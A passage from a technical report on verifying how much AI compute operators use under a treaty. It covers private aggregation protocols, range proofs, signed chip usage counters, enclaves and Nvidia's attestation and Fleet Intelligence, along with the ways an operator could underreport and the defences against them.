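If each side of a treaty runs one of the two servers, each can be sure that its operators' figures stay private, because it controls one of the two shares of each figure. But each side can also lower the total, and under a shared cap both might want to.

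Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh considered protecting the total against dishonest servers but decided that this would weaken privacy too much. If the total must come out right even when k of the s servers fail, the other s − k must be able to compute it on their own. If those s − k servers were dishonest, they could run the same computation on a single operator's report and read the figure. Privacy would therefore hold against at most s − k − 1 dishonest servers, which is zero when there are two servers and one is allowed to fail.

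Su and colleagues accept this trade-off in their system, SCIF, which checks inputs and always delivers a result as long as fewer than a third of the servers are malicious. It therefore needs at least four servers to tolerate one malicious server. But with four servers, any two could pool their shares and read an operator's figure. SCIF is fast enough for operators, since the servers took less than 40 seconds with 500 clients.

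### Range proofs on commitments

With only four operators reporting once a month, the older, slower proofs that Prio was designed to avoid are practical. By Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's count, they take two exponentiations per multiplication, or 54 for C's 27 bits, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Anyone can check these proofs, so their soundness does not depend on the servers, and this matters more here than speed.

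They work on commitments of a particular type, the Pedersen commitment. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, write it as

commitment = x·G + o·H

where x is the hidden number, o is a random number, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how one relates to the other. Pedersen commitments, unlike the hash-based kind, add up: the sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

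This property makes it possible to check the servers. In the four-operator example, C could publish a commitment to each of its two shares and send each server its share with the matching random number. Each server checks that its share fits the commitment. The two commitments add up to a commitment to C's figure, and C attaches a range proof for that. At the end of the month, server 2 publishes its subtotal and the sum of its four random numbers. Anyone can now add up the four commitments to server 2's shares and see whether they match. If server 2 has taken 10 million off its subtotal, they won't match, and everyone will know which server is responsible. (The shares have to wrap round at the same large prime as the commitments.)

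Under this design, C could not enter minus 40 million even with both servers' help, and neither server could change its subtotal unnoticed. The 20 million would still pass. Prio's bound holds against unlimited computing power, but this guarantee depends on operators being unable to solve the discrete logarithm problem, the mathematical problem behind Pedersen commitments. An operator that could solve it, as a large quantum computer could, would be able to open a commitment to any number.

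*TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) describes a two-server system. One server receives each client's encrypted data, and the other receives only a short secret that helps decrypt it. The second server adds up the secrets and gives the first server the sum, which decrypts only the total. If anyone cheats and the protocol halts, TAPAS produces evidence of who did it. According to the paper, an honest server in Elsa, an earlier two-server system, cannot tell whether a client sent bad data or the other server falsely reported a failed check. Both the regulator and an operator accused of sending an invalid report would want the evidence TAPAS produces.

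TAPAS was 93 times as fast as Prio when each client submitted 262,144 numbers, but this speedup matters little to an operator that submits one. The choice between its two kinds of proof matters more. Bulletproofs, a compact form of range proof, enforce the limit exactly but rely on discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could break. Lattice proofs rely on problems that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers, but they usually accept values somewhat beyond the stated limit. In compute reports, this could let slightly negative entries through at the lower end.

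*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system with a single server, which a regulator could run. Clients encrypt their data, the server adds up the encrypted values, and a group of clients helps it decrypt the sum. This takes three rounds of messages regardless of the number of clients, and malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting within the permitted range. But Ma and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and they chose their test settings for at most 5% corrupt clients, whereas one dishonest operator in a group of four would be 25%.

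Both systems come from federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Numbers in that field can be negative, so the usual rule limits their size but not their sign. Under that rule, with a limit of 72 million, C's entry of minus 40 million would pass. Operators would instead need to subtract 36 million from their figure and prove that the result is between minus 36 million and 36 million, which would show that the original figure is between 0 and 72 million.

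### Tighter rules and the honest reports they reject

A proof can enforce any rule that someone can write as equations, so a regulator could narrow the range until 20 million no longer fits. But honest figures also vary, so a narrower range could exclude some of them too. The table applies four invented rules to C, assuming that C truthfully entered 60 million last month and that the other operators are honest. All figures are in chip-hours.

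| Rule | C's permitted range | Does 20 million pass? | Lowest possible total | Honest report that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 ordinary bits | 0 to 134.2 million | Yes | 165 million | None |
| Ceiling at installed capacity | 0 to 72 million | Yes | 165 million | 78 million, after C adds 30,000 chips that the regulator has not yet counted |
| Ceiling, plus a floor at half of capacity | 36 to 72 million | No | 201 million | 30 million, in a month when the chips ran for 300 hours each |
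| Change of at most 20% from last month | 48 to 72 million | No | 213 million | 84 million, after C opens a hall with 40,000 more chips |

The ceiling does not prevent understatement, but it limits how much one operator can overstate to offset another's understatement. With 27 ordinary bits, B could overstate its 45 million by 40 million and cancel C's understatement completely. B's 75,000 chips can run at most 54 million chip-hours in the month, so a ceiling set at that capacity would let B add only 9 million.

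Such a ceiling rarely rejects an honest report if the regulator keeps it up to date. A ceiling calculated for 30 days would be too low in a 31-day month, when C's chips could run for 74.4 million chip-hours. Updating the ceiling can also cause errors because, as Barnes and colleagues warn, Prio3 does not tie a report to the maximum that the client's software assumed. Suppose C adds 10,000 chips and the regulator raises the ceiling from 72 million to 79.2 million, but C's software keeps the old one. An entry of 70 million would pass the check, but the servers would count it as 77.2 million because the last bit now has a larger weight. The operator and the servers could prevent this by including the ceiling in the "context" label that Prio3 mixes into each report, so that a mismatch would make the proof fail.

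A ceiling also tells the servers how many chips each operator has. To avoid this, C can commit to its number of chips, n, as well as to its figure, x, and prove that 720n − x is not negative. Anyone can compute the commitment to 720n − x from the other two, so the proof reveals neither number. The proof does not show that n is right, and an operator that hides a hall will leave that hall's chips out of n too.

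A floor catches the entry of 20 million, but C can then enter 36 million and hide 24 million instead of 40 million. The regulator might therefore want to keep the floor secret. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe a variant of Prio, intended for purposes such as spam detection, in which the servers run a secret rule themselves. This variant protects privacy only if the servers follow the protocol. C would also learn from each rejection, and if it could resubmit freely, it could raise its entry step by step until one passed.

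The limit on monthly change looks the strictest in the table, and it would be cheap to enforce. The servers could keep their shares of last month's figure, y, and have C prove that neither 5x − 4y nor 6y − 5x is negative. With 28 more bits for each of these, M rises to 83, and the chance of a false proof passing is still only about 9 in 10^18. But C can get round the rule by lowering its entry by 20% a month:

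| Month | Entry (million chip-hours) | Hidden (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 38.4 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 35.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 40.3 |

By the fifth month C is reporting less than 20 million chip-hours, every entry has passed, and C has hidden about 139 million chip-hours in all. If C had lied from its first report, the rule would never have caught it. The rule would also delay a return to honest reporting, because C could raise its figure by at most 20% a month and would need seven months to get from 20 million back to 60 million.

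The honest reports that this rule rejects are often the ones an operator most wants to keep private. A jump of 40% may mean that C has opened a hall or started a large training run. The failed report reveals to the servers that C's use has changed sharply, and C has to explain the change to get its figure accepted. An operator that expects this has a reason to falsify its reports by smoothing the figures in advance.

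Rules could also compare operators with one another. In the example, A, B and D would show their chips busy 83% of the time, while C's entry of 20 million implies 28%. Lesaignoux and colleagues built a system that applies a similar rule. It excludes any client whose data differs too much from the average and publicly proves that it did so correctly, without revealing which clients it excluded. At the scale they tested, producing and checking the proofs took minutes, which would be fast enough for a monthly report. However, their central computer sees every client's data, so the system shows that correct use of such a rule can be proved but does not combine the proof with a private sum. A compute regulator would also have to question outliers rather than exclude them, because excluding C's 20 million would lower the total further. An operator whose chips are idle for ordinary reasons, such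 as a delayed power connection, would look the same as one that lies.

Tight rules work better against honest mistakes than against deception. If C enters 60,000 instead of 60 million, a floor or a limit on monthly change rejects the report, and C will correct it. An operator that wants to deceive can submit the lowest figure that passes, so a range prevents underreporting only as far as its lower end tracks true use. A floor based on C's electricity consumption would track C's true use more closely than one based on its number of chips, and a proof that C's figure matches signed meter readings would permit only one value.

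## Proofs that a hidden figure comes from signed meter readings

C's entry of 20 million chip-hours is valid, because it lies between zero and 72 million, but no set of meters recorded it. A certified input has to pass a stricter test, in which the operator proves that the figure matches data signed by another party or device. Each of C's chips could sign the number of hours it ran, and C would then prove that its figure is the sum of those numbers.

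The signer has to be someone who knows the real number and has no reason to help C. If C signed and published a commitment to 20 million, the signature would show who entered the figure, so C could not disown it if an inspector later found the true one, but it would not prove that the figure was correct. For medical data, the signer might be a hospital, which signs a patient's results once and then plays no further part. For compute, the obvious signer is the chip itself or a device attached to it.

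The servers cannot check such a signature in the usual way, because that requires the signed message, which contains the number C wants to hide.

### Checking signatures inside or outside the computation

*Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways round this. The parties can check the signature inside the multiparty computation, by carrying out every step of the check on shares of the signed number. This keeps the number hidden, but it is slow because the check requires a great many multiplications of hidden numbers. Alternatively, the owner of the number can prove outside the computation that it holds a signature on the number, without revealing it. This takes much less computation, but it also requires a way to tie the number in the proof to the number in the shares. Otherwise C could prove that it holds a signature on 60 million but split 20 million into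 shares.

Dutta and colleagues measured both on datasets of 500 rows and 10 columns. With three parties, the computation took 33 seconds without any signatures and 273 seconds with the check inside. The outside proof added 5.7 seconds and 14.4 kilobytes of messages to a computation that already moved more than 8 gigabytes. With seven parties, the inside check took about an hour and the outside proof added 8.2 seconds.

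The tie between proof and shares relies on the fact that shares add up. In a simplified version with two servers, let P = x·G + o·H be a Pedersen commitment to the signed number x, with o as the random number that hides it. C splits both x and o into shares. Each server picks two random numbers, r and s, and publishes A = r·G + s·H. Only then does a verifier draw a random challenge, c, and each server answers with

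z = r + c × (its share of x)

w = s + c × (its share of o)

Everyone can now check that

(z1 + z2)·G + (w1 + w2)·H = A1 + A2 + c·P

The answers do not reveal the shares, because r and s mask them. If P contains 60 million but C's shares add up to 20 million, the two sides differ by c × 40 million × G, so the check fails unless c is zero.

In this simple form, one server that sends a wrong answer can make an honest operator fail the check. Dutta and colleagues therefore use shares with built-in redundancy, which lets the servers correct a wrong answer. This requires more than half of the servers to be honest, so it doesn't work when one of only two servers is dishonest.

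The two-server sum can instead use the commitments to C's two shares from the range proofs, which add up to a commitment to C's figure. C then has to prove that this combined commitment contains the signed number. Su and colleagues' system for four or more servers has a general version of this step. A client commits to its input, then proves to each server that the shares match the commitment and that the input satisfies a chosen rule, which could be that the input is the sum of specific signed counts.

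Dutta and colleagues also cite an earlier design by Marina Blanton and Myoungin Jeong (2018), who added certified inputs to two existing protocols. One tolerates dishonesty in fewer than a third of the computing parties, and the other in any number of them. With three parties and the second protocol, certification took about 400 microseconds per number, so 100,000 numbers would take around 40 seconds. The version they timed is fast because the signer signs a commitment to the numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Anyone can check that signature, and the owner only has to prove that it knows what the commitment contains. The signer should not choose G and H, however, because a signer who knew how they were related could open a commitment to any number.

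Both sets of timings are for a signer that signs a whole table of numbers at once, which would suit an independent meter covering an entire data center. In the three-party tests by Dutta and colleagues, the added time rose from 18 seconds for 10,000 numbers to 246 seconds for 40,000. If that trend continued, 100,000 numbers would add roughly 25 minutes. But C's chips would sign separately, producing 100,000 signatures instead of one.

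### What C would prove about its 100,000 readings

Nobody appears to have built such a system for AI chips, so this design combines tested parts, and the case that they work together rests on reasoning. At the end of the month, each chip signs a short record containing its identity, the period, a fresh challenge and its count of hours. C commits to the whole file of records and proves four things about it without revealing any record.

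| C proves that | Otherwise C could |
|---|---|
| Every signature is genuine and comes from a real chip's key | Make up the readings |
| Every record carries the right period and challenge | Resubmit a quiet month's 30 million |
| No chip's identity appears twice | Use an idle chip's reading again in place of a busy chip's |
| The counts add up to the figure in the shares | Hold readings for 60 million and enter 20 million |

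The challenge is a random number that C could not have known in advance. Chips already answer challenges when they attest to their software. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the steps for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The checker generates a random number and requests a report, a processor on the GPU supplies signed measurements, and the checker verifies the signature and the chip's certificate. These measurements describe the chip's firmware and driver but do not include a count of hours.

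For monthly counts, the regulator should publish the challenge after the month has ended, and each chip should keep the finished month's count until then. If the regulator published the challenge on the 10th, C could ask each chip for its count that day, when a busy chip might have run for only 200 hours, and submit those records as the month's total. Both servers could contribute to the random number, so that neither could tell C the number in advance.

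A chip might instead keep a running total, like a car's odometer. C would then need two readings from each chip and would prove the difference between them. Each month would have to start from the previous month's final reading, because otherwise C could choose a later starting point and leave out the hours in between.

To prove that no identity appears twice, C can sort the records by identity and prove that each identity is larger than the one before. That takes 99,999 comparisons, each a small range proof on the difference between two hidden numbers. If an identity repeats, the difference is zero and the proof fails.

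Duplicates help C only if someone checks the number of records. Suppose the servers expect 100,000 records, and half of C's chips ran for 700 hours and the other half for 500. The true use is still 60 million chip-hours, but C could submit every 500-hour reading twice and report 50 million. If nobody checked the number of records, C could report even less just by leaving out the 700-hour readings.

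The sorting proof covers only one operator's records, so it would not reveal that D had replaced readings from its own busy chips with readings from C's idle ones. Digital identity cards have a similar weakness. Frigo and shelat (2024) point out in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* that a dishonest user can copy a credential to another user, and that an anonymous proof makes the copy hard to detect. Issuers respond by tying the credential to secure hardware in the owner's phone, which must take part each time the credential is used. A similar hardware check would not stop operators that cooperate, because C could have its chips answer any challenge D received.

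A monthly serial number could stop operators from using the same signed record more than once. Each chip would compute a random-looking number from the month and its own secret, and include it in the signed record. The operators would reveal these numbers to the servers, which would reject any that appeared twice. The servers could not use a serial number to identify the chip or link its records from different months, but they would learn how many records each operator had submitted.

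### Signatures that suit proofs and signatures that chips use

Some signature schemes make hidden numbers easy to handle. Dutta and colleagues use two of them, BBS+ and PS. A PS signature on the numbers m1, m2 and so on has two parts, and the signer computes the second from the first:

σ2 = σ1^(k + m1·k1 + m2·k2 + …)

The k's are the signer's secret keys. The signed numbers appear only in the exponent, so their owner can prove statements about them with the same kind of challenge and answer that ties a commitment to shares. Before showing the signature, the owner multiplies fresh random values into both of its parts so nobody can tell whether two proofs used the same signature.

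NVIDIA (2025) lists a 384-bit elliptic curve and the hash function SHA-384 for its device attestation. A later version of the document names ECDSA as the signature scheme for the firmware of several parts, including the switches that connect GPUs. ECDSA is a widely used standard, but it hashes the message before signing, so a proof about a hidden message has to repeat the hash bit by bit. The proof then has to repeat the signature check in arithmetic that most proof systems handle inefficiently.

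Replacing ECDSA would be slow. Frigo and shelat report that the secure hardware in phones supports only older standard schemes such as RSA and ECDSA and is hard to change once people own it. Many state bodies that issue identity documents also have signing hardware limited to those two. AI chips may be easier to update, and a signed usage count would need new firmware or new hardware anyway. But hardware companies plan for their signing keys to last. For example, an IETF wiki reproduces a certificate that Nvidia issued for signing reference data about a network card. It uses ECDSA and is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039.

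### The cost of proving 100,000 signatures

Until recently, a proof on this scale would have been infeasible with ECDSA or RSA signatures. Frigo and shelat mention a 2016 system that took 31 seconds to prove one RSA signature. At that speed, 100,000 signatures would take 36 days.

Their own system proves one ECDSA signature in 58.8 milliseconds, two in 87 and three in 110, on a single thread of a server processor. It can also prove the hash. A 52-byte record, with 8 bytes for the identity, 4 for the period, 32 for the challenge and 8 for the count, fits in one SHA-256 block, which can hold up to 55 bytes of message. In the longest test, with 32 blocks, the proof took about 9 milliseconds per block. The table scales these times up to 100,000 records.

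| Proof | Measured time | For 100,000, on one thread |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, one at a time | 58.8 ms | 98 minutes |
| ECDSA, in batches of three | 110 ms per batch | 61 minutes |
| SHA-256 hash of each record | about 9 ms | 15 minutes |
| BBS+ signature, for comparison | 10.2 ms | 17 minutes |

With batches of three, signatures and hashes together take about an hour and a quarter. Each server would need about eight minutes to check the signature proofs. C can divide the records among many processors, as long as it also proves that the identities keep increasing from one batch to the next.

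Real proofs would take more computation than the tests did. The tests used 256-bit keys, and by a rough count of the arithmetic, Nvidia's 384-bit keys would take three to four times as long. The tests also treated the signer's public key and the hash of the message as public. C would have to hide both, because the key identifies the chip, and anyone who knew the other three entries could work out the count from the hash by trying all 721 possible counts.

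Programmers who want to protect Bitcoin from quantum computers have to hide a key in much the same way. *PQ provers for P2PKH outputs* (2026) compares proof systems that let an owner show they know a public key with a given hash and a valid ECDSA signature under that key, without revealing either. C would also have to show that each key belongs to a genuine chip. It could prove that the manufacturer signed the key, which adds at least one more signature per chip. If C commits to its list of keys, it can prove this once and refer to the list every month.

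Proofs about a complete digital identity document give a more cautious estimate of the time needed. Such a document is similar to a signed reading because an issuer vouches for the device's key and the device signs a fresh message. According to Frigo and shelat, a phone can produce the whole proof in about 1.2 seconds. At that speed, 100,000 readings would take 33 hours on one core, or about half an hour on 64. An operator with 100,000 AI chips can easily do this once a month.

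C would still need to link the proof to its shares, which may use arithmetic modulo a different prime from the signature proof. Frigo and shelat solved a similar problem in their own system, which proves hashes in one kind of arithmetic and signatures in another, so a dishonest prover could use different values in the two parts. The system therefore requires the prover to commit to both versions of a value, then uses a random key to compute a short checksum of each. The proof shows that the checksums match, which they almost certainly wouldn't if the values were different.

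The proof's security depends only on a hash function, which a quantum computer would not easily break. But a large quantum computer could work out a chip's secret ECDSA key from its public key. C could then sign any counts it chose, and a proof based on them would still pass verification.

### Chips that sign commitments

A design based on Blanton and Jeong's trick would need less computation. Each chip would put its count into a Pedersen commitment, sign the commitment along with its identity, the period and the challenge, and give C the random number that opens the commitment. C would send the servers all 100,000 signed commitments. The servers could check the signatures in the ordinary way and confirm directly that the identities differ and the period is right. The commitments add up to a commitment to the sum of the counts, which the servers would compare with the commitments to C's two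 shares. C would only have to prove that both contain the same number.

This would take minutes of computing and perhaps 20 megabytes of data, and would not require hiding the signatures. C's total and each chip's count would stay private, but the servers would learn which chips C has and how many. Hiding the number of chips would not be worth an hour of proving where operators must declare their capacity anyway, as the 2024 US proposal would have required for large clusters. A state that wanted to hide how many chips it has from a treaty partner would probably prefer the slower proof.

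Having one device sign for all eight chips in a server would also reduce the number of signatures. C would have 12,500 records instead of 100,000, and proving their signatures one at a time would take about 12 minutes. However, everyone would have to trust that device's count for all eight chips.

### An enclave that does the addition

All these proofs are substitutes for running a short program that reads the records, checks the signatures, rejects duplicates and adds up the counts. A trusted enclave, a part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot access, could run that program directly. Attestation would show the operators which program the enclave was running, and they would then send it their encrypted records. An ordinary processor can check 100,000 signatures in a few minutes, so speed would not be a problem.

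The hardware is already on sale. Confidential computing is meant to keep data confidential and unaltered while a computer works on it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how it spread from CPUs to GPUs with the Hopper generation. Intel (2026) offers a single procedure that attests a protected virtual machine together with its H100 or B200 GPUs.

An enclave changes whom the operators have to trust. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a protected module that speeds up private computation between two parties, and they write that it "relocates trust to the modules rather than removing it". The modules have access to the inputs, and the security proof does not cover physical attacks. If the regulator housed the enclave, the operators would have to trust that nobody could pry it open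 and read their records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk because the records never leave the operator.

C could instead run its own enclave, which would check C's records and sign a commitment to their sum. The two servers would add up the operators' figures as before. The enclave would see only C's data, so no secrets would depend on it. But C could falsify the total by breaking into the enclave, and it would have a motive to do so and the machine in its own building. A proof is safer for this use, because C gains nothing by tampering with the computer that produces it.

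Attestation alone also doesn't stop false inputs. Xue and colleagues treat replayed material and substituted inputs as separate threats. Their module keeps a ledger that prevents anyone from reusing one-time values, but a party can still substitute its input. An enclave that accepted a typed figure from C would still add the false 20 million. To do better, it has to check the chips' signatures, periods and identities, as the proof does.

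### Which records C submits

With either method, C can no longer invent a number. All its chips ran for 600 hours, and 20 million is not a multiple of 600, so no selection of their readings adds up to 20 million. C also can't reuse last month's readings, which carry the wrong period and challenge, or count a low reading more than once.

But C still decides which records to submit. If it submits records from only 33,333 chips, the counts add up to 19,999,800 chip-hours. The signatures are genuine and the identities are distinct, so the proof passes. It would also pass if the chips had signed false counts. Users can reset the performance counters in existing AI chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). If each of C's 100,000 chips had signed for 200 hours instead of 600, C's certified figure would be 20 million chip-hours.

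## Whether a chip's signed counter can be trusted

A proof over signed readings does not check whether the readings are accurate, so C's certified figure is only as accurate as the counts its chips sign. The accuracy of those counts depends on what happens inside each chip before it signs them.

No AI chip today appears to sign a count of its own use. A signed counter would have to combine parts that current chips have for other purposes, so the best available evidence of how well it would work is the evidence on those parts.

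### From a busy chip to a signed record

Suppose a chip counts the time it spends working. Its circuits add one to a hardware counter for every clock cycle in which the arithmetic units are busy. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so a 32-bit counter would return to zero about every two and a half seconds. Firmware, the built-in software that manages the chip, has to read the counter before that happens and add the count to a running total, which it saves in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. After the month ends, a security processor on the chip signs the total as part of the monthly record.

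| Step | What must hold | Whom the regulator has to trust | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Every busy cycle reaches the counter | The chip's designer and the factory | The chip signs a faithful copy of a wrong number |
| Counting | Only approved firmware can change the total | Whoever writes and signs the firmware | One bad version makes every chip that runs it undercount |
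| Storage | The total survives restarts and never goes down | The designer of the chip and its circuit board | Hours disappear from the total |
| Signing | Nobody can read or copy the key | Whoever creates the keys | The operator can sign any number it likes |

Chips already keep some lifetime totals. Nvidia lists, among the data its monitoring software collects, a persistent count of memory errors that only ever increases, which helps owners decide which chips to retire. The energy counter in the same list resets whenever someone reloads the driver, the software that the computer uses to control the chip. If a usage counter reset in the same way, C could erase recorded hours at any time by reloading the driver.

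Storage can also fail if the total is kept in a separate memory chip next to the processor, because the operator might restore an old copy of its contents. Fuses inside the processor would limit how far the total could be wound back, because a blown fuse can't be repaired. If the processor blew one fuse for every 24 busy hours, it would need about 1,800 fuses for five years of constant use, and C could never wind the total back by more than a day of use.

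Nvidia's chips already have most of what they would need to sign a counter. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the factory burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses, and only a dedicated security processor can read it. The key that signs attestations comes from a hierarchy of keys rooted in the silicon. The chip also runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, although signed firmware can still have flaws.

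Outsiders can check little of this. Nvidia's patents assign the attestation report to one security processor, but a company presentation suggests another. Researchers could not determine which is right, because only one part of the system's software is open source. The discrepancy doesn't matter to a customer, but a regulator would rely on the same closed design for its count.

The chip maker is involved in every row of the table. It could make a mistake, or its government could order it to sign firmware that undercounts. Under a treaty between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's counters and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. The problem is worse when an operator designs its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs, because the signer and the operator would be the same company.

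### What AI chips sign today

Nvidia's data-center chips sign attestation reports about their identity and software. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a checker can learn from a report. Version 3.0 has 31 detailed entries, none of which measures use. They include the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, the status of its certificates, whether secure boot and debugging are enabled, and whether the report answers the right challenge.

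C could therefore prove today that a particular chip is genuine and runs a particular firmware version, but not that it ran for 600 hours. Attestation would still support a signed counter. If outside experts had examined one firmware version and found that it counts correctly, a regulator could use attestation to check whether a chip was running it. The regulator could also use the entry on debugging to refuse readings from any chip with debugging tools switched on, since these tools are used to inspect a chip and change its state.

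An attestation describes the chip at the moment of the request, whereas a usage count covers a month. C might spend three weeks running an older firmware version that Nvidia signed before anyone noticed a flaw in it, then return to the approved version before the check. To rule this out, the signed record would have to list every firmware version that ran during the month.

Honest chips can also fail attestation. Some NVIDIA chips can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that this repair changes the measurements that attestation checks, so older drivers report a mismatch even though nobody has tampered with anything. If one in a thousand of C's chips failed for such a reason, the regulator would have to ask about 100 chips every month. It could not simply drop their readings, because that would lower C's figure.

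Chips also produce a great deal of usage data that they do not sign. Programs read it through the driver, on a computer that the operator controls. Users can reset some of these performance counters, but even an accurate counter that nobody could reset would not make the reported number trustworthy, because C's software can change an unsigned number before it reaches anyone else.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

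The largest existing system for reporting on AI chips to an outside party is probably Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from Nvidia. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The aim is to make smuggling harder by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The service covers over 100,000 data-center chips, about as many as the invented operator C has.

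This is a change from 2025, when Nvidia introduced the service as optional and stressed that its chips have no hardware tracking technology. The company can now make a monitoring tool a condition of doing business, without a new law, because buyers want the chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia who would readily install the tool if it helped customers get approval.

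The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. Some of the data describes the machine, such as each chip's serial number and the server's public internet address. The rest is a stream of readings, including temperature, power, energy, memory errors and how busy each part of the chip is. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so operators can see what it collects.

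For integrity checks, which run daily or on demand, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration. According to NVIDIA, the agent sends these measurements to a verification service run by the company, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support this attestation. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, support only the monitoring.

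Nvidia describes these signatures for firmware measurements, not for usage readings. The usage readings come from an agent that the operator runs with full administrator rights and can remove with a one-line command given in NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. This was not a weakness for Nvidia's original purpose of helping owners find overheating or idle chips, because owners have no reason to deceive themselves. It also matters less for detecting smuggling, where the main question is whether a particular chip is where it should be. A compute regulator would instead be asking how much the chips were used, and the operator would have a motive to underreport.

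Fleet Intelligence also does not provide the privacy of a private sum, because Nvidia receives detailed readings from each enrolled server and could add them up without any cryptography. An operator might accept this from a supplier whose chips it needs, but a state is unlikely to accept it from a company based in a rival state.

### Busy hours, operations and energy

An accurate count of chip-hours can still understate the quantity that a rule is about, because laws on AI usually set thresholds in operations. The number of operations in a chip-hour depends on how precise the numbers are and on how well the software keeps the chip supplied with data. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

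| What one H100 does for 600 hours | Busy hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic at 20% of peak speed | 600 | 4.3 × 10^20 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed | 600 | 8.6 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed | 600 | 1.7 × 10^21 |

Whether a training run uses 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic can determine whether it crosses a legal threshold. In 40 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, H100s using 16-bit arithmetic reach a little over half the threshold in the 2024 US proposal. With 8-bit arithmetic, they exceed it, performing 1.15 × 10^26 operations in the same hours. Training this way is practical, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. If C did the same and reported every hour truthfully, a regulator that assumed 16-bit arithmetic would conclude that the run was well below the threshold.

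Sparsity creates a similar ambiguity. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and Nvidia's advertised peak speeds for sparse work are double the ordinary ones because they include the skipped multiplications. A counter that records only the multiplications carried out would show half as many for the same job. Either method could be reasonable, but the rule has to specify which one applies.

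"Busy" also needs a definition. One reading in Nvidia's list is the share of cycles in which a core has at least one group of tasks assigned to it, but the core may still be waiting for data. Fleet Intelligence also collects readings of how often the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic, are active, with separate figures for several number formats. These readings are a closer measure of the work done.

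Operators can evade a rule that counts whole busy hours by running chips just below the level at which an hour counts as busy. Suppose an hour counts only if the chip averages at least 30% of its peak speed. C normally runs its chips at 40% for 600 hours. If it ran them at 29% for all 720 hours instead, it would still do 87% of its usual work, and every chip's signed count would correctly show zero busy hours. A counter that adds up active cycles avoids this problem because it has no threshold.

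Energy is harder to disguise, because all computation uses some. But the energy per operation varies with the chip's design, its clock speed and the number format. Chips usually use less energy per operation when they run more slowly, so by slowing its chips, C could reduce its energy reading by more than it reduces its work. Idle chips also use power, so the reading includes energy used while no work is being done.

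Because no single unit solves all of these problems, a chip could sign several totals, such as energy and the active cycles in each number format, and C would prove the sum of each. The regulator could then estimate operations much more closely than from hours alone, but it would also learn roughly what kind of work the operators were collectively doing, because training and running finished models tend to use the chips differently.

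### Resets, copied keys and altered sensors

An operator that wants a lower reading can interfere with the stored total, the key or the sensor, and the regulator sees something different in each case.

If C could reset the count after 400 of the 600 hours, each chip would sign for only the remaining 200, and the signature, period and challenge would still be correct. A chip could include the number of resets in its signed record, but large clusters restart machines all the time after ordinary faults, so a restart is weak evidence of cheating. A total that restarts cannot affect would protect better.

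With a copy of a chip's key, C could sign any count for that chip without the chip itself, and later checks on the signature would not reveal the forgery. If the theft were discovered, the manufacturer could revoke the chip's certificate, and the attestation results already have a field for this. But each chip has a different key, so to hide 40 million chip-hours by entering zero for chips that ran 600 hours each, C would need the keys of about 66,700 chips. An attack that took a technician a day per chip would be a poor way to get them, but a firmware flaw that exposed every key would make it easy.

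If someone alters a sensor, the chip signs a wrong number even though its firmware is genuine and its key is secret. Clock-cycle counters are hard to alter because they are on the same piece of silicon as the circuits they measure, but a power sensor on the circuit board is easier to reach.

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the secure hardware in server processors. All three required physical access to the server and fairly cheap equipment. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that sign attestations, so the researchers could produce valid attestations for a machine that no longer had the protections it claimed. The keys belonged to the processors, not to GPUs, but TEE.fail showed that they also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends on the processor next to the GPU.

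Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks, and AMD said it had no plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia said physical security around the servers could reduce the risk. Relying on physical security is reasonable for a cloud customer, since a large data center has guards and locked rooms, but not for a compute regulator, because the operator employs the guards and could be the attacker.

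The same difference affects attestation more generally. Confidential computing assumes that the data center may be hostile and that the customer's own protected software can be trusted to check the GPU. An operator reporting its own use may control both the data center and that software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* notes that Nvidia excludes attacks that open the chip's package from its threat model because it considers them highly impractical. That may well be true for an intruder, but an operator owns its chips, can work on them in private for months, and can afford to destroy a few while learning how to open them.

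### Keys that nobody can replace

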